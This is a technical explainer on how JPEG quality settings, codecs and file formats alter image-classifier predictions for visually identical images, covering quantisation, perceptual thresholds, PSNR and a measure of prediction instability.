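# How JPEG Quality and File Format Change Image-Classifier Predictions When Images Look Identical

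## From image file to predicted label

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "backpack" or "water bottle". It sometimes returns different labels for two copies of a photograph that look identical to people and differ only in JPEG quality setting or file format.

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) started from raw photos of bottles, purses and backpacks taken on an iPhone and a Samsung phone. They saved each photo as JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF, then ran all four files through MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, with its weights fixed. The versions looked almost identical, but some got different labels. These are not adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters to fool a classifier. MobileNetV2 is old by now, but the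 four formats are still in everyday use, and classifiers still turn a file into a label in much the same way.

### One photo, step by step

Take a phone photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels and a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that has long served as the standard test for this task. The usual version has 1,000 categories. The software between the file and the label does roughly this:

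1. A decoder reads the compressed file and rebuilds a grid of pixels.
2. Most lossy codecs keep brightness apart from colour, so the software converts the result to red, green and blue values, normally whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the file carries a colour profile (a note on exactly which red, green and blue the numbers stand for), the software may apply it or ignore it.
3. The software shrinks the picture. A common recipe brings the shorter side down to 256 pixels, which here gives 341 by 256.
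4. It cuts out the central square of 224 by 224 pixels.
5. It divides each value by 255, subtracts an average and divides by a typical spread, so that the inputs centre on zero.
6. The network turns those 150,528 numbers into one score per category.
7. The program reports the category with the highest score.

Steps 1 to 5 are the preprocessing. Write D for decoding and colour conversion, R for the rest of the preprocessing, and f_k for the network's score for category k. The whole route is then

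label = the k that makes f_k( R( D(file) ) ) largest

and the only thing that gets past D is a grid of pixels.

No step is designed to remove small differences between copies. Suppose a red value is 121 in one copy and 120 in the other. With the usual ImageNet constants (the spread for red is 0.229), that becomes a difference of about 0.017 at the network's input, which isn't rounded away because the network computes with fractions. Shrinking the image does average out much of the difference. Each pixel of the 341 by 256 picture stands for about 140 pixels of the phone photo, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel, to a degree that depends on the resizing method. The remaining difference can still change the label, because the program prints only the class with the highest score. If "purse" scores 0.412 and "backpack" 0.409, the program prints "purse", but if the first score falls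 by 0.002 and the second rises by 0.002, it prints "backpack". The gap between the top two scores is called the margin, and the printed label doesn't show how large it is.

In real life, images are compressed before they are preprocessed, and experiments have to follow the same order. In *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues (2020) compressed their test images before applying each model's own preprocessing, such as the crop to 224 by 224. They note that the reverse order is easier to program but does unrealistically heavy damage. This is because JPEG works on squares of 8 by 8 pixels, and each square covers far more of the scene once a large photo has been shrunk.

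### Container, codec and quality setting

People use "format" for three different things. A codec is the method that turns pixels into compressed data and back. A container is the file structure around that data, which also holds metadata such as the colour profile or camera orientation. The quality setting, or quality factor, is a number, chosen by the user or set by default, that controls how coarsely the encoder rounds the image data.

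The extension .webp identifies a file's container but not whether its compression is lossy or lossless. *WebP Image Format*, the specification by Zern, Massimino and Alakuijala, defines the container as RIFF, a general structure made of labelled chunks. The image data is either in a chunk labelled "VP8", which is lossy and decodes to something close to the original pixels, or in one labelled "VP8L", which is lossless and decodes to exactly the original pixels.

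*The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (Sneyers, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) describes HEIF as a container that can carry several codecs, including the old JPEG, though it usually carries HEVC, a video codec from 2013. HEIF with HEVC inside is called HEIC and has been the default for iPhone photos since 2017. AVIF, which is common on the web, uses a restricted form of the same container with a different video codec, AV1. Knowing that a file is HEIF is therefore not enough to tell which codec changed its pixels or how much.

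Now for a thought experiment. Decode a JPEG file and save the resulting pixels as a PNG. PNG is lossless, so decoding the PNG gives back exactly the numbers that went in:

D(photo.png) = D(photo.jpg)

Everything after D therefore gets the same input. A deterministic classifier, which always computes the same output from the same input, must return the same 1,000 scores and so the same label, even though the container and codec are new and the file is probably several times larger. If the label does change between two files, the cause is a difference in their pixels, not their file extensions.

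This argument holds only if the PNG contains the same pixels that the classifier's own decoder would have produced, since different JPEG decoders can produce slightly different pixel values. The conversion also has to preserve the colour profile and orientation. HEIF files, for instance, can include instructions to rotate or crop the picture, and a program that ignores them can pass a sideways photo to the network. If any of these errors changes the prediction, the cause is still the changed pixels, not the file extension.

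Cidon and colleagues loaded one fixed set of images onto five phones with different processors and classified the images on each phone. With PNG files, no phone mislabelled an image that another labelled correctly. With JPEG files, a few predictions differed, which they traced to two phones that decoded the files to slightly different pixels. These results fit the simple account that identical pixels give identical labels, but a test of five phones and one small network cannot rule out that differences in processor arithmetic sometimes matter.

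Two .jpg files of the same image, saved by the same program, can hold noticeably different pixels if one has quality 85 and the other quality 50. Changing the format can also leave the image data unchanged. JPEG XL, a newer format meant to replace JPEG, can store the compressed numbers of an existing JPEG file exactly as they are, in about 20% less space. Sneyers and colleagues designed it so that the original JPEG file can be recovered byte for byte.

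If a classifier's label changes between the JPEG and WebP versions of an image, that result alone doesn't show which difference between the files caused the change. The files differ in codec, in how coarsely each encoder rounded values, and often in how much colour detail each encoder kept.

### How JPEG changes the pixels

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) published the JPEG standard as *Information Technology* (1992). The standard fixes the core of the method but leaves much to the software. Si and Lyu (2025), in *Tamper-Evident Image Using JPEG Fixed Points*, list the steps a typical encoder takes, and the account below follows their order.

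The encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Brightness is a weighted sum,

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

and the colour channels, Cb and Cr, record how far blue and red depart from it. (The standard itself leaves the choice of colour space to the application. This one is near-universal for photos.)

The encoder then applies chroma subsampling, written as 4:2:0, which keeps every brightness value but only one Cb and one Cr value for each 2 by 2 square of pixels. This reduces the data for four pixels from twelve numbers to six, before the part of JPEG that most people think of as compression begins. It works because human vision is much less sharp for colour than for brightness.

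The encoder then divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, padding the edges if the channel's width or height is not a multiple of 8. A block in a subsampled colour channel covers 16 by 16 pixels of the photo.

Each block goes through the discrete cosine transform, or DCT. It rewrites the 64 values as 64 coefficients, each of which gives the strength of one fixed wave pattern in the block. With f(x, y) for the values, shifted down by 128 so that they centre on zero, the coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

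F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x, y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

where the sum runs over all 64 positions, C(0) = 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. F(0, 0), the DC coefficient, is eight times the block's average. The other 63, the AC coefficients, run from broad gradients up to F(7, 7), a pattern that flips between light and dark at nearly every pixel. The transform on its own loses nothing, and an inverse transform recovers the block.

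The loss occurs during quantisation. A table of 64 whole numbers gives a step size for each coefficient. The encoder divides the coefficient by its step, rounds to the nearest whole number, and stores the result. The decoder multiplies that number by the step, so it recovers each coefficient only as a multiple of its step. Steps are larger for fine patterns than for broad ones, and in a typical block most of the fine coefficients round to zero.

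The last step, entropy coding, packs the whole numbers into fewer bits without losing information. The encoder stores each DC value as its difference from the previous block's and reads the AC values in a zigzag from coarse to fine, so that the zeros bunch together. It then usually applies Huffman coding, which gives shorter codes to more common symbols.

The decoder reverses the encoding steps. It rounds the rebuilt values to whole numbers and clips them to the range from 0 to 255, then enlarges the colour channels to full size and converts the image back to red, green and blue. The image therefore loses information in the colour conversion (a little, through rounding), the subsampling, the quantisation and the decoder's rounding. The quality setting controls quantisation, but the other losses can occur at any quality, so even a JPEG saved at quality 100 is not lossless.

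### What the quality number does

The ITU's JPEG standard has no quality number and no default quantisation tables. It leaves the tables to applications, which may tune them to their images, displays and viewing conditions. The quality scale up to 100 comes from libjpeg, the free JPEG library that the Independent JPEG Group first released in 1991. Its faster descendant, libjpeg-turbo, still uses libjpeg's rule for converting a quality number into quantisation tables, in the source file *jcparam.c*.

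The library starts from two base tables, one for brightness and one for colour, which it takes from examples in an annex to the standard. It turns the quality Q into a percentage S:

S = 5000 / Q for Q below 50

S = 200 − 2Q for Q from 50 up

and computes each step size as

step = floor( (base × S + 50) / 100 ), but at least 1

For baseline JPEG, the variety that every decoder can read, the library also caps the quantization step at 255. Quality 50 uses the base tables unchanged, and quality 75, the library's default, halves them. According to a comment in the code, the standard describes the base tables as giving "good" quality and the halved tables as giving "very good" quality. Above 50, each extra point of quality reduces every step by 2% of its base value. Quality 80 therefore does not mean that 80% of the picture is preserved.

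For example, the base entry 99 belongs to the finest brightness pattern, F(7, 7), and to most colour patterns. Suppose the coefficient in a particular block is 40.

| Quality | S | Step for base 16 (average brightness) | Step for base 99 | A coefficient of 40 comes back as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 90 | 20 | 3 | 20 | 40 |
| 85 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| 80 | 40 | 6 | 40 | 40 |
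| 75 | 50 | 8 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 100 | 16 | 99 | 0 |

A JPEG encoder divides each frequency coefficient in a block by a step size and rounds the result to an integer, which the decoder multiplies by the same step. At quality 100, the step is 1, so a coefficient of 40 stays at 40. At quality 85, the step is 30, so 40 divided by 30 gives 1.33, which rounds to 1, and the decoder restores 30. At quality 50, the step is 99, so the quotient is 0.40, which rounds to 0, and the pattern that the coefficient represents disappears from the block.

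In the rows in between, quality 80 restores this coefficient exactly, while the nominally better quality 85 is off by 10 and quality 75 is off by 10 in the other direction. Quality 80 does better here by luck, and over a whole picture lower quality does more damage on average. But each setting rounds to its own set of multiples, and these sets mostly do not line up, so lowering the quality changes the pattern of errors as well as removing more information.

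The DCT preserves total squared error, so an error of 10 in one coefficient spreads over the block's 64 pixels as a typical change of 10/8, or 1.25 brightness levels out of 255. For the finest pattern, no pixel changes by more than about 2.4 levels. Removing the coefficient, as quality 50 does here, gives a typical change of 5 levels and a largest change of nearly 10. JPEG preserves the block's average brightness much better. At quality 50 its step is 16, or two brightness levels, so rounding shifts the average by at most one level. A real block has errors in many coefficients at once, and these add up.

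A JPEG file contains the quantisation tables needed to decode it but, as Ehrlich and colleagues point out, not the quality number that produced them. Software can guess the number from the tables if the encoder used the libjpeg rule. Not all encoders do, so "quality 85" is only well defined together with the name of the encoder. Mozilla's MozJPEG and Google's Jpegli are newer encoders designed to outperform libjpeg-turbo, and Jpegli makes some of the rounding depend on the content of the picture. Any JPEG decoder can read their output, but there is no reason to expect the same pixels as from libjpeg-turbo.

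The quality number also does not set the colour subsampling. By default, libjpeg-turbo halves the resolution of the colour channels in both directions at every quality level, but applications can override this. Two programs may therefore both save at "quality 95" while only one keeps the full colour detail.

### PNG, WebP and HEIF

The World Wide Web Consortium's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (2025), the current standard, describes PNG as a format for lossless storage, with 1 to 16 bits per value. Its compression method, Deflate, is also used in ZIP files. It replaces repeated stretches of data with references to earlier ones and then applies Huffman coding. A PNG encoder may offer a compression level, which trades encoding time against file size without changing the pixels. However, some tools shrink PNG files by reducing the picture to a small palette of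 colours before encoding it, which can change the pixels.

Lossy WebP stores a picture as a single frame of VP8, a video codec that Google acquired and released in 2010. JPEG transforms each block more or less on its own, whereas VP8 first predicts a block from neighbouring pixels that the decoder already has, then transforms and quantises only the difference from the prediction. Smooth areas and straight edges are easy to predict and take few bits. Sneyers and colleagues list two limits that no setting removes: 4:2:0 subsampling and 8-bit values in a "limited range", which uses only part of the scale from 0 to 255. Even at its highest quality setting, lossy WebP therefore does not reproduce every pixel of an ordinary photo exactly. Lossless WebP, which arrived in 2012, is a separate codec without that problem. The specification recommends a particular conversion from VP8's colour channels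 to red, green and blue but allows others, and Zern and colleagues warn that results may then differ between decoders.

HEIF photos on phones are usually compressed with HEVC, which codes each picture as a stand-alone video frame. HEVC works much like VP8 but has more ways to predict a block and a choice of block sizes, so the encoder can use large blocks for sky and small ones for foliage. HEIF can also assemble a large photo from separately coded tiles, which lets a phone use a hardware video encoder that cannot handle the whole photo at once.

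These lossy codecs cause little visible change at high quality, but their artifacts differ under heavy compression. JPEG shows the edges of its 8 by 8 blocks, ripples around sharp outlines, and general blur. The video codecs include deblocking filters, which smooth the boundaries between blocks after decoding, so a heavily compressed HEIF or WebP picture tends to look softer and cleaner than a JPEG. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, compressed one face photo with many codecs, limiting each file to 1,024 bytes. JPEG and its successor JPEG 2000 severely distorted the photo, while the other conventional codecs kept the structure of the face but lost skin texture.

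A compressed image can look clean without being faithful to the original. In 2013, some Xerox photocopiers were found to be changing numbers in scanned documents, such as a 6 into an 8, even though the copies looked crisp. Sneyers and colleagues trace this to lossy compression with JBIG2, a codec for black-and-white pages that saves space by reusing one stored shape for several similar ones. Photo codecs do not swap shapes in this way, but a deblocking filter is also meant to make the picture more pleasant to look at, which does not necessarily bring each pixel closer to its original value.

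These differences make quality numbers useless for comparing one codec with another. The libjpeg number scales a table of 64 step sizes. VP8 has its own scale of step sizes, indexed from 0 to 127. HEVC uses a parameter from 0 to 51, where larger numbers mean coarser rounding and the step size doubles every six points. A program that offers a quality slider from 1 to 100 for WebP or HEIF has to map it onto these scales, and its developers choose the mapping, so quality 80 in WebP is not equivalent to quality 80 in JPEG.

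Default settings have the same problem, since each encoder's developers chose a default for their own purposes. When Cidon and colleagues saved their photos with every format at its default, the average JPEG was about five times the size of the average WebP. Their comparison fairly represents what happens when someone converts files without changing the settings. It is a poor guide to whether WebP as a codec disturbs predictions more than JPEG does, because the two defaults did not compress equally aggressively. Comparing the codecs themselves requires holding something else equal. Hurtik and Sochor fixed the file size. An experimenter could instead match how visible the damage is, which is arguably the right choice for a question about pictures that look identical.

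### Compressing a second time

Most pictures that reach a classifier have gone through a lossy encoder more than once. For example, a phone saves a photo, a messaging app recompresses it, and a website recompresses it again. The effect of the later compressions depends on whether they repeat the first one exactly.

Resaving a JPEG with the same codec and settings changes it very little. The coefficient of 40 that became 30 at quality 85 is now an exact multiple of the quantization step, so saving again at quality 85 leaves it at 30. Only the decoder disturbs the coefficients, because it rounds pixels to whole numbers between saves, which moves the coefficients slightly off their multiples. Si and Lyu prove that after finitely many rounds of the same JPEG compression, a block reaches a fixed point, a state that further rounds do not alter.

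The proof that a block eventually stops changing under repeated JPEG compression relies on the two roundings in each round. Quantisation moves the block to the nearest point at which all coefficients are multiples of their steps, and the decoder then rounds that point to the nearest block of whole numbers between 0 and 255. The old block was also made of whole numbers in this range, so the new block is at least as close to the quantised point as the old one was. The next quantisation moves the new block to its nearest permitted point, which is no farther away than the previous one. The distance between a block and its quantised version therefore never grows. Because there are finitely many possible blocks, the distance cannot shrink for ever, and once it stops shrinking, the block has stopped changing. In tests on a million random blocks, the changes faded out as the theorem predicts, typically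 within a few rounds.

The proof covers greyscale blocks. For colour, Si and Lyu argue more briefly that subsampling does not interfere, assuming that the same colour samples are dropped and restored each time without mixing with their neighbours. Software that averages colours when subsampling, or interpolates smoothly when restoring them, breaks that assumption, so the result is less certain for real colour files than for grey ones.

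When the quality changes between saves, a file's last quality setting does not determine its pixels. If the earlier coefficient of 40 is saved directly at quality 65, where S is 70 and the step is 69, it rounds up to one step and comes back as 69. If it is saved at quality 85 first, it becomes 30, which is less than half of 69, so the second save at quality 65 turns it into 0. Both final files have the same format, encoder and quality setting, but the pattern is nearly twice as strong as it should be in the first and gone from the second. Cropping or resizing between saves has a similar effect, because the new blocks straddle the old ones and the coefficients are no longer multiples of the first save's steps.

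Converting an image from one codec to another adds the second codec's errors to the first's, and the accumulated damage is usually called generation loss. Hurtik and Sochor measured it for face recognition using the equal-error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected matches are equally common. Recompressing with the same codec was mostly harmless, as was converting between modern codecs, which usually raised the error rate by less than about one percentage point. But going from JPEG XL to HEIF raised it by 16 to 21 points, and going from JPEG XL to AVIF by 7 to 13. The files were only about one kilobyte, a tiny fraction of the size of a normal photo, and matching faces is a different task from classifying images into categories, so these results are no reason to expect jumps that large from a phone photo. They do show that the damage depended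 on the particular pair of codecs, so knowing that each codec was safe on its own was not enough to predict it.

Repeated compression also complicates experiments on classifiers, because the standard test pictures are already JPEGs. Ehrlich and colleagues point this out for ImageNet and for COCO, a widely used collection for locating objects in pictures. A researcher who saves an ImageNet picture at quality 85 is compressing it for at least the second time, and the "uncompressed" reference version is a decoded JPEG that already contains rounding errors. Cidon and colleagues avoided this problem in their format comparison by starting from raw photos.

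## When two versions of a picture look identical

Whether two versions of a picture look identical depends on the viewer, the screen, the viewing distance, and how the viewer compares them. Researchers therefore define "identical" with a test. The just noticeable difference, or JND, is the smallest change that observers detect under stated viewing conditions. A lossy file that differs from the original by less than this is visually lossless under that test. Researchers who study classifiers often skip the test and judge by eye, as Cidon and colleagues did with their phone photos.

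Some people spot a flaw that others miss, so the definition also needs a percentage. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) sets the threshold at the distortion that a randomly chosen observer has a 50% chance of detecting. Display size, viewing distance, room lighting and how the images are shown shift that threshold, so a JND value means little without its test conditions.

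For one picture and one codec, let d be the level of distortion and J the lowest level that a given person notices. J differs from person to person, so Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale crowdsourced subjective assessment of picturewise just noticeable difference*, treat it as a random variable and define the satisfied user ratio,

SUR(d) = P(J > d)

which is the share of people who see no difference at level d. The usual threshold is the level at which this share falls to 50%. Mikhailiuk, Ye and Mantiuk (2021), in *The effect of display brightness and viewing distance*, are stricter and accept a picture as visually lossless only if at most 25% of observers can see the damage. The same file can pass the looser definition and fail the stricter one. And even a file that passes may look different to a sizeable minority.

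These definitions compare a compressed picture with its original, but a classifier may receive two compressed versions. Each version can differ from the original by slightly less than the threshold, yet the two can differ visibly from each other if their errors go in opposite directions. Invisible differences can also add up over a series of versions. A JPEG at quality 60 looks like one at 59, which looks like one at 58, and so on, but quality 60 and quality 5 look clearly different. Strictly, then, showing that the JPEG and the WebP of a photo look identical requires testing that pair directly.

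### Side by side, flicker and triplets

In the test closest to ordinary viewing, a person looks at the original and compressed pictures side by side and says whether they differ. This is hard because the viewer has to remember details while looking from one picture to the other. Testing all 100 JPEG quality settings this way would take far too long. Hu, Wang and Kuo (2015) describe a faster method in *A GMM-Based Stair Quality Model for Human Perceived JPEG Images*. The viewer compares the pictures at the two ends of a range of settings. If they differ visibly, the software splits the range in half, and the viewer repeats the comparison for each half.

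A flicker test alternates the two versions in the same place several times a second, so areas that differ blink. The standard ISO/IEC 29170-2, also known as AIC-2, uses such a test to sort compressed pictures into visually lossless and visually lossy. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues found that flicker at 8 Hz was about twice as sensitive as a side-by-side comparison. The test is much stricter than everyday viewing, so a picture that fails it may still look identical to its original when the two are shown side by side.

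AIC-2 shows whether a picture passes or fails, but not how far it is from the threshold. The committee's newer standard, AIC-3, can measure fractions of a JND. It uses triplets, each with an original and two compressed versions. In *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024) tried the method in two forms. In the boosted form, the software enlarges the pictures, doubles each pixel's difference from the original, and alternates each compressed version with the original so that it flickers. The viewer picks the side that flickers more, or answers "not sure". In the plain form, the pictures are unaltered, and the viewer holds a button to switch between the compressed version and the original, at most twice a second. The boosted form makes small differences detectable, and researchers can use the plain answers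 to convert the boosted scale back to ordinary viewing.

A statistical model then turns the choices into distances. When two versions are one JND apart on this scale, viewers pick the more distorted one 75% of the time. That agrees with the 50% definition above if viewers who see no difference guess. Half the viewers see the difference and half of the rest guess correctly, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

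Testolina and colleagues collected about 440,000 responses on 250 compressed pictures, made from five originals with five codecs at ten levels each. With boosting, viewers reached 75% correct at roughly half the distortion needed without it. The AIC-2 flicker threshold should lie between these two levels, since flicker is more sensitive than switching slowly with a button but less sensitive than flicker with enlargement and amplification. Only 53% of the crowd workers' batches of answers passed a check for carelessness, which required at least 70% correct on pairs with an obvious difference.

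### Where people begin to notice

The USC Media Communications Lab built an early dataset of this kind, MCL-JCI, from 50 source images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. It saved each one as a JPEG at every quality from 1 to 100. More than 150 volunteers, 30 for each set, compared pictures side by side on a 65-inch television two metres away, with the quality 100 version standing in for the original. According to Lin and colleagues, the viewers could tell apart only five to seven levels across the 100 settings. Hu and colleagues therefore model perceived quality as a staircase that stays flat over a range of settings and then drops. Few of the drops fall at high quality, so most people would see no change between, say, quality 95 and 90.

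Lin and colleagues' dataset, KonJND-1k, is much larger, with 1,008 source photos of 640 by 480 pixels. Half have JPEG versions and half have versions in BPG, a still-image format based on HEVC, the codec inside most HEIF files. The viewers were crowd workers at their own computers. Each worker matched an on-screen frame to a credit card so that the software could show every photo 13.8 cm wide, for viewing from 30 cm. The worker then moved a slider from the original towards heavier compression and stopped at the first visible flicker. Of the 503 workers who took a qualifying test, 371 passed and 317 took part in the study. Removing doubtful answers left about 42 per photo.

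In *JPEG and BPG visually lossless image compression via KonJND-1k database*, Bondžulić, Stojanović and colleagues (2024) found that people begin to notice a change in JPEG images at qualities between 31 and 79, depending on the photo, and most often between 40 and 45. For BPG, the threshold for noticing a change ranges from 25 to 34 on HEVC's scale of 0 to 51, and is usually around 30. At the threshold, JPEG files were on average about 40 times smaller than the uncompressed picture and BPG files about 80 times smaller, although the two formats were tested on different photos.

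The range from 31 to 79 shows differences between photos, with viewers' answers combined into one threshold for each photo. Individual viewers vary far more. Lin and colleagues measured viewers' agreement with an intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in the answers that comes from differences between photos. It was 0.20 for JPEG, so the other four fifths came from differences between people and noise in their answers. The correlation was only 0.34 in MCL-JCI, which was run in a laboratory.

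The typical KonJND-1k threshold of 40 to 45 may be too low. Honda, Maeda and Fukushima (2023), in *Dataset of Subjective Assessment for Visually Near-Lossless Image Coding*, object that untrained people using a slider tend to stop where the damage is already obvious, so they can finish faster. *Compression Ratio as Picture-Wise Just Noticeable Difference Predictor* (2025) used a formula fitted to KonJND-1k to predict thresholds for three other datasets, all based on side-by-side laboratory tests. The laboratory viewers generally noticed smaller errors than the formula predicted. If KonJND-1k's flicker test is more sensitive than a side-by-side test, they should have noticed only larger ones. Hurried crowd workers might explain the result, but so might the larger pictures or the different screens.

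The dataset Honda and colleagues made at Nagoya Institute of Technology is unusual in covering JPEG, WebP and HEIF together. They compressed ten greyscale photos of 512 by 512 pixels at five settings per format, running WebP both with and without its deblocking filter. Thirty people compared every compressed picture side by side with its original, at normal size and enlarged to twice the width and height, giving 12,000 judgments. The experimenters told viewers beforehand where blocks and blur might appear. JPEG and WebP qualities ranged from 20 to 70 at normal size and from 50 to 90 for the enlarged pictures. Honda and colleagues report how many people noticed the damage in each picture, rather than a single threshold quality.

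Nagoya Institute of Technology's *MIDD* page describes a newer colour set, which adds 45,360 judgments of JPEG pictures and of patches cut from them. Some of the pairs are identical, which shows how often people report a difference that isn't there. The sample values for one photo are 97% at quality 20, 90% at quality 30 and 70% at quality 40. The page labels these as the share of viewers who found the picture visually lossless, but a share that falls as quality rises only makes sense as the share who saw a difference. If so, most viewers still noticed the compression of that photo at quality 40, even side by side.

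All of these numbers depend on viewing conditions. Mikhailiuk and colleagues tested ten photos in JPEG and ten in WebP with 19 observers, at two distances (40 and 80 cm) and two screen brightnesses, similar to a dimmed phone and an ordinary monitor. The quality setting needed for a compressed photo to look identical to the original was highest on the bright screen at close range and lowest on the dim screen from farther away. Brightness seemed to matter more than distance, and the size of both effects depended on the photo. In one photo, most observers noticed the damage in the same large, smooth patch of sky, and the thresholds for that photo hardly changed with viewing conditions.

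### Quality 70, and quality 50 on a large photo

The common rule of thumb that nobody can see JPEG compression above quality 70 seems about right for most photos, but it doesn't hold for every photo or viewer. In KonJND-1k, the thresholds at which a typical viewer begins to notice compression cluster well below 70, but the highest was 79. More attentive viewers will see damage at settings above these thresholds. The rule also assumes an encoder that follows the libjpeg scale.

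Whether a 12-megapixel phone photo saved at quality 50 looks identical to the original depends mostly on how large it is displayed. In KonJND-1k, 640 pixels spanned 13.8 cm, so each of JPEG's 8 by 8 blocks was about 1.7 mm wide on the screen. In a photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels shown at the same width, each block is only 0.27 mm wide. A full-HD monitor has to shrink this photo to 1,440 by 1,080 pixels, which leaves fewer than three screen pixels across each block. Shrinking largely cancels the errors within a block, and at quality 50 the block's average brightness is off by at most one level out of 255. Nearly any phone photo saved at quality 50 should therefore look identical to the original at normal viewing size. This is an inference from the geometry, since none of the studies above tested phone photos fitted to a screen. The most likely exceptions are photos with a smooth sky, where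 no texture hides a small step between blocks.

At 100% zoom, where one photo pixel fills one screen pixel, the KonJND-1k figures become a fair guide. Quality 50 is slightly above the usual threshold of 40 to 45 but well below the highest, 79, so a copy saved at 50 will look identical to the original for many photos and different for others. Above 100% zoom, the difference is probably visible in most photos. Bondžulić and colleagues show a photo at quality 62, its threshold, where differences from the original are very hard to find. When they enlarge a 150-by-150-pixel patch, the blocks become visible.

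### PSNR and other stand-ins for the eye

Human tests are slow and expensive, so engineers usually compute a number from the pixels instead. The oldest such number still in wide use is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. Take the difference between the two versions at every pixel, square it, and average the squares to get the mean squared error, MSE. For 8-bit pictures,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

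in decibels (dB). Higher means closer to the original, and identical pictures have an infinite PSNR. If the typical error (the square root of the MSE) is one level out of 255, PSNR is 48 dB. Five levels give 34 dB, and each doubling of the error takes off about 6 dB.

PSNR measures the size of an error but not whether anyone can see it. In the JPEG data that Bondžulić and colleagues analysed, the PSNR at which viewers began to notice errors ranged from 23 to 43 dB, depending on the photo. That is a typical error of less than 2 levels in one photo and about 17 in another. Busy foliage hides errors that stand out in a clear sky. In the Nagoya data, the rank correlation between PSNR and the share of people who noticed a difference had a strength of only 0.18 for JPEG at normal size, below 0.1 for WebP, and 0.46 for HEIF, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A measure based on how well edges survive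 reached about 0.8 for all three formats.

For some photos, Bondžulić and colleagues found ranges of JPEG quality settings where PSNR fell as quality rose. This can happen when rounding at the lower setting happens to change enough of a photo's coefficients very little, as with the coefficient of 40 at quality 80.

Newer measures model human vision, but they are unreliable for differences near the threshold. In *JPEG AIC2026*, Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,618 compressed pictures from 70 originals, using 17 codecs or codec configurations, and computed 36 quality measures on them. The measures often ranked two similar pictures in opposite orders. For each original and codec, the target was 20 closely spaced levels of distortion, from about 0.2 to 4 just-noticeable differences (JND), as estimated by one of the measures, ColorVideoVDP. Human ratings are still to come,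 so the dataset doesn't yet show where people begin to notice a difference. For some photos, even the highest-quality lossy WebP setting couldn't get distortion down to the lowest target of 0.2 JND, partly because WebP uses 4:2:0 color subsampling.

### Thresholds for classifiers

In *Just Noticeable Difference for Deep Machine Vision*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that a classifier can tolerate distortion down to a PSNR of 9.56 dB, on average, before it changes its label. That corresponds to a typical error of about 85 levels, a third of the brightness scale. By the same measure, replacing a photo whose values typically lie 64 levels from mid-grey with a plain mid-grey rectangle would be a smaller distortion, at 12 dB.

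At first sight this is hard to square with classifiers that change their label when a photo goes from PNG to JPEG. The explanation lies in how Jin and colleagues made the distortion. They trained a network to look at a picture x and produce a distortion e that keeps the labels of four classifiers while being as large as possible. In its basic form, the network minimises

Σ CE( C_n(x + e), C_n(x) ) + γ / |e|

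where C_n is the output of the n-th classifier and CE, the cross-entropy, grows when the outputs with and without the distortion disagree. The last term shrinks as the distortion grows, so it rewards large distortions, and γ sets the balance between the two aims. The network also receives a map of the regions that the classifiers rely on, and further terms steer the distortion away from them. If the classifiers recognise a car by the car, the network can wreck the trees.

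Jin and colleagues then compared this shaped distortion with random noise of the same size on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. The classifiers kept 100% of their original labels with the shaped distortion but only 15.55% with the noise, not much better than picking one of the ten categories at random. The four classifiers were AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, designs from 2012 to 2017, so the 9.56 dB figure applies to classifiers of that generation. A toy example can show the simpler cause of the gap between the two kinds of distortion.

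Whether a change to a picture alters a classifier's answer can depend on the direction of the change as well as its size. For example, a classifier that looks at only two pixels might answer "purse" if the left one is brighter and "backpack" if it isn't. The pixels start at 121 and 120. Brightening both by 80 levels lowers PSNR to 10 dB, but the left pixel is still brighter, so the answer is still "purse". Darkening only the original left pixel by 2 levels changes the answer to "backpack", even though PSNR is 45 dB and most people couldn't see the change.

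Jin and colleagues showed that some very large distortions are harmless, not that all smaller ones are. Their network used the classifiers' outputs to search for harmless directions. A JPEG encoder has no information about the classifier. Its quantization tables are designed for human vision, and rounding determines the direction of its errors. Most of these errors don't change the label, but a few move a picture with a small margin into another category.

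A useful threshold for machines therefore has to come from the errors that real codecs introduce. Researchers who design compression for machines use two such measures. Just recognizable distortion is the level of compression at which a given model begins to fail at its task, such as naming an object. The satisfied machine ratio is the share of a collection of models that still perform acceptably on a compressed picture. *Compression Ratio as Picture-Wise Just Noticeable Difference Predictor* mentions it as the counterpart of the satisfied user ratio, which is based on human viewers. If "acceptably" means "with the same label as before", the satisfied machine ratio is closely related to the disagreement rate, except that it counts models for one picture rather than pictures for one model.

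Both measures work best if a model that fails at one quality setting also fails at every lower one. When Jin and colleagues gradually scaled their shaped distortion down to nothing, the labels held all the way. But JPEG's pattern of errors changes from one quality setting to the next. A label could change at quality 85, return at 80 and change again at 75. A search that halves the range at each step, like the one for human viewers, could miss this.

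## Prediction instability and the phone-photo experiment

A classifier's label for a photo can change at one quality setting and change back at the next, so measuring the effect means following individual photos. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct, can miss these changes. If one photo's label goes from right to wrong and another's from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same.

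Cidon and colleagues introduced a second measure, instability, for this reason. They count an image as unstable if the classifier labels at least one version of it correctly and at least one version clearly incorrectly:

instability = (images with at least one right and at least one wrong version) / (all images)

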